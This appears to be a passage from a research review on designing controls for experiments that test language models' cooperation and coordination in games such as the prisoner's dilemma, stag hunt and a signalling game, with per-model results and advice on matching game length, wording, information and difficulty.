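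The set contains a much closer pair. Its mildest prisoner's dilemma has T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Its standard stag hunt swaps the values of T and R but otherwise has the same payoffs, so mutual cooperation yields 4 and defecting on a cooperator yields 3. If a model cooperated in the stag hunt and defected in the prisoner's dilemma, that swap would be the likely reason. The stag hunt is still not an ideal control, because defecting yields more on average against a partner who chooses at random (2.5 versus 2).

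#### Cooperation in the last round

The known last round tests motive better than the coordination scores do, because cooperating in it can't increase later payoffs. The table gives the percentage who cooperated, averaged over the ten cooperation games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 56 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 59 | 59 |
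| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 61 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 54 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 47 | 2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the ninth rounds but in none of the last rounds of its 61 games, so its earlier cooperation was evidently strategic. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 41 of its 72 games. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but says it may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. However, defecting in the last round takes very little backward reasoning, since a model only has to notice that no rounds are left.

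Habit could also produce this result. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. A model that copies its opponent's last move regardless of payoffs would keep doing so in round ten, and so would one that cares about treating cooperators well. Raising T in the last round could help separate the two, because a model that cares only moderately should defect once T is high enough, while one that only copies should not change its behavior.

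The nine most advanced models, including every model in the table except GPT-5 Nano, played only against fixed programs, with one game per combination. The other sixteen also played each other and had five games per combination. The two models at the extremes of the cooperation range therefore faced different opponents. This hardly matters for GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 2% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated. It matters more for Claude Haiku 4.5, which cooperated 40% of the time on average. Haiku's opponents had cooperated in the previous round about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had done so 72% of the time. Some of the difference between these two models may come from their opponents, although a cooperative model also leads its opponents to cooperate more.

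### When agreeing is the hard part

Players who want exactly the same thing can still fail if success depends on guessing what the other will do. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this in games where the players share all points and can't agree on anything beforehand. In one game, Ann sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from her partner, a stranger. She can turn on a light that he can see, or leave it off, without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and collect 1 point. If the game continues, the stranger can guess which animal it is, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and collect half a point.

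The light would be a perfect signal if both knew what it meant, but "on" could stand for either animal. If the stranger guesses, and reads the signal as Ann intends with probability p, signalling earns

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 for certain, so Ann should signal only if p is above 0.75. With no prior agreement, p should be about 0.5, so signalling earns nothing on average.

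Even copies of the same model often got this wrong. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points over 100 games and ended with zero or less in 53% of them. Pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 and failed in 9%. Pairs of different models scored less than the safe 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither meaning was inherently better and chose "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog. Selfish and altruistic players have the same aim in this game, so these failures are not evidence about motive.

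Stronger models did not reliably do better. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually found the safe solution. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time with high reasoning effort and never with low effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time even with high effort. GPT-5.2 removed it about 75% of the time, but only 5% when told that its partner was an identical copy, evidently because it then relied too heavily on the signal.

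A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 to score the safe 5 points in every game. They could carry out the solution but hadn't recognised that they needed it. But in a ten-round version, the same instruction lowered their averages from 96 and 83 points to 50, because they took the safe 5 points in every round instead of using the early rounds to establish a signal.

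This kind of difficulty can make results from different games look alike. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which presents games as high-stakes scenarios, models did well in games without conflict, but both models cooperated in only 47% of prisoner's dilemmas. They chose the same option in only 47% of Battle of the Sexes games, about as often as two coin tosses would match. The prisoner's dilemma result may reflect selfishness, but the Battle of the Sexes result could come entirely from the models having no way to agree on whose preference should win.

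### What a good control keeps the same

If the control differs from the original game in anything besides the conflict of interest, that difference could explain the change in behaviour. Game length is easy to overlook. GPT-5-mini answered every request in a 10-round version of Yadav and colleagues' task but only about 55% in the 20-round version, although sharing was free in both. The amount of history in the prompt can also matter. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate in a trust game was 10% with no history, 54% with one round of history and 7% with forty.

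The wording should also stay the same, apart from the payoffs. Hayler and colleagues changed "on" and "off" to red and blue lights, and in another test translated the rules into German. Several models played differently even though the payoffs were the same. If a control also introduces the players as teammates, the experimenter can't tell whether the word "teammates" or the payoffs made them cooperate.

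Keeping the information the same takes more thought. In Yadav and colleagues' task, paying everyone an equal share of the revenue would remove the conflict, but it would also make every figure on the public revenue board identical, so agents could no longer see who was completing the most tasks. Showing each agent's number of completed tasks in both versions would solve this. Replacing the partner with a program whose strategy the player knows removes most social motives, but it also changes the information by removing uncertainty about the partner's strategy.

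Difficulty is the hardest property to match between a control game and the original. The energy reserve with abundant renewal was too easy a control, while training reinforcement learners on a shared reward can make a task harder. Testing an agent alone leaves out the difficulty of working with another agent. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), two agents each see a different half of a maze and have to agree on a route. Of the 32 models tested, many that solved mazes well alone did worse when paired with an identical copy, though both copies had the same goal of reaching the exit.

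An experimenter can test how hard Ann's two games are to understand, separately from her motives, by asking which button would earn the two players the most in total. The answer is C in both games, whatever the stranger does. If an agent answers correctly far more often for the mirror image than for the original, the original is harder to understand, and that may explain some of the difference in cooperation.
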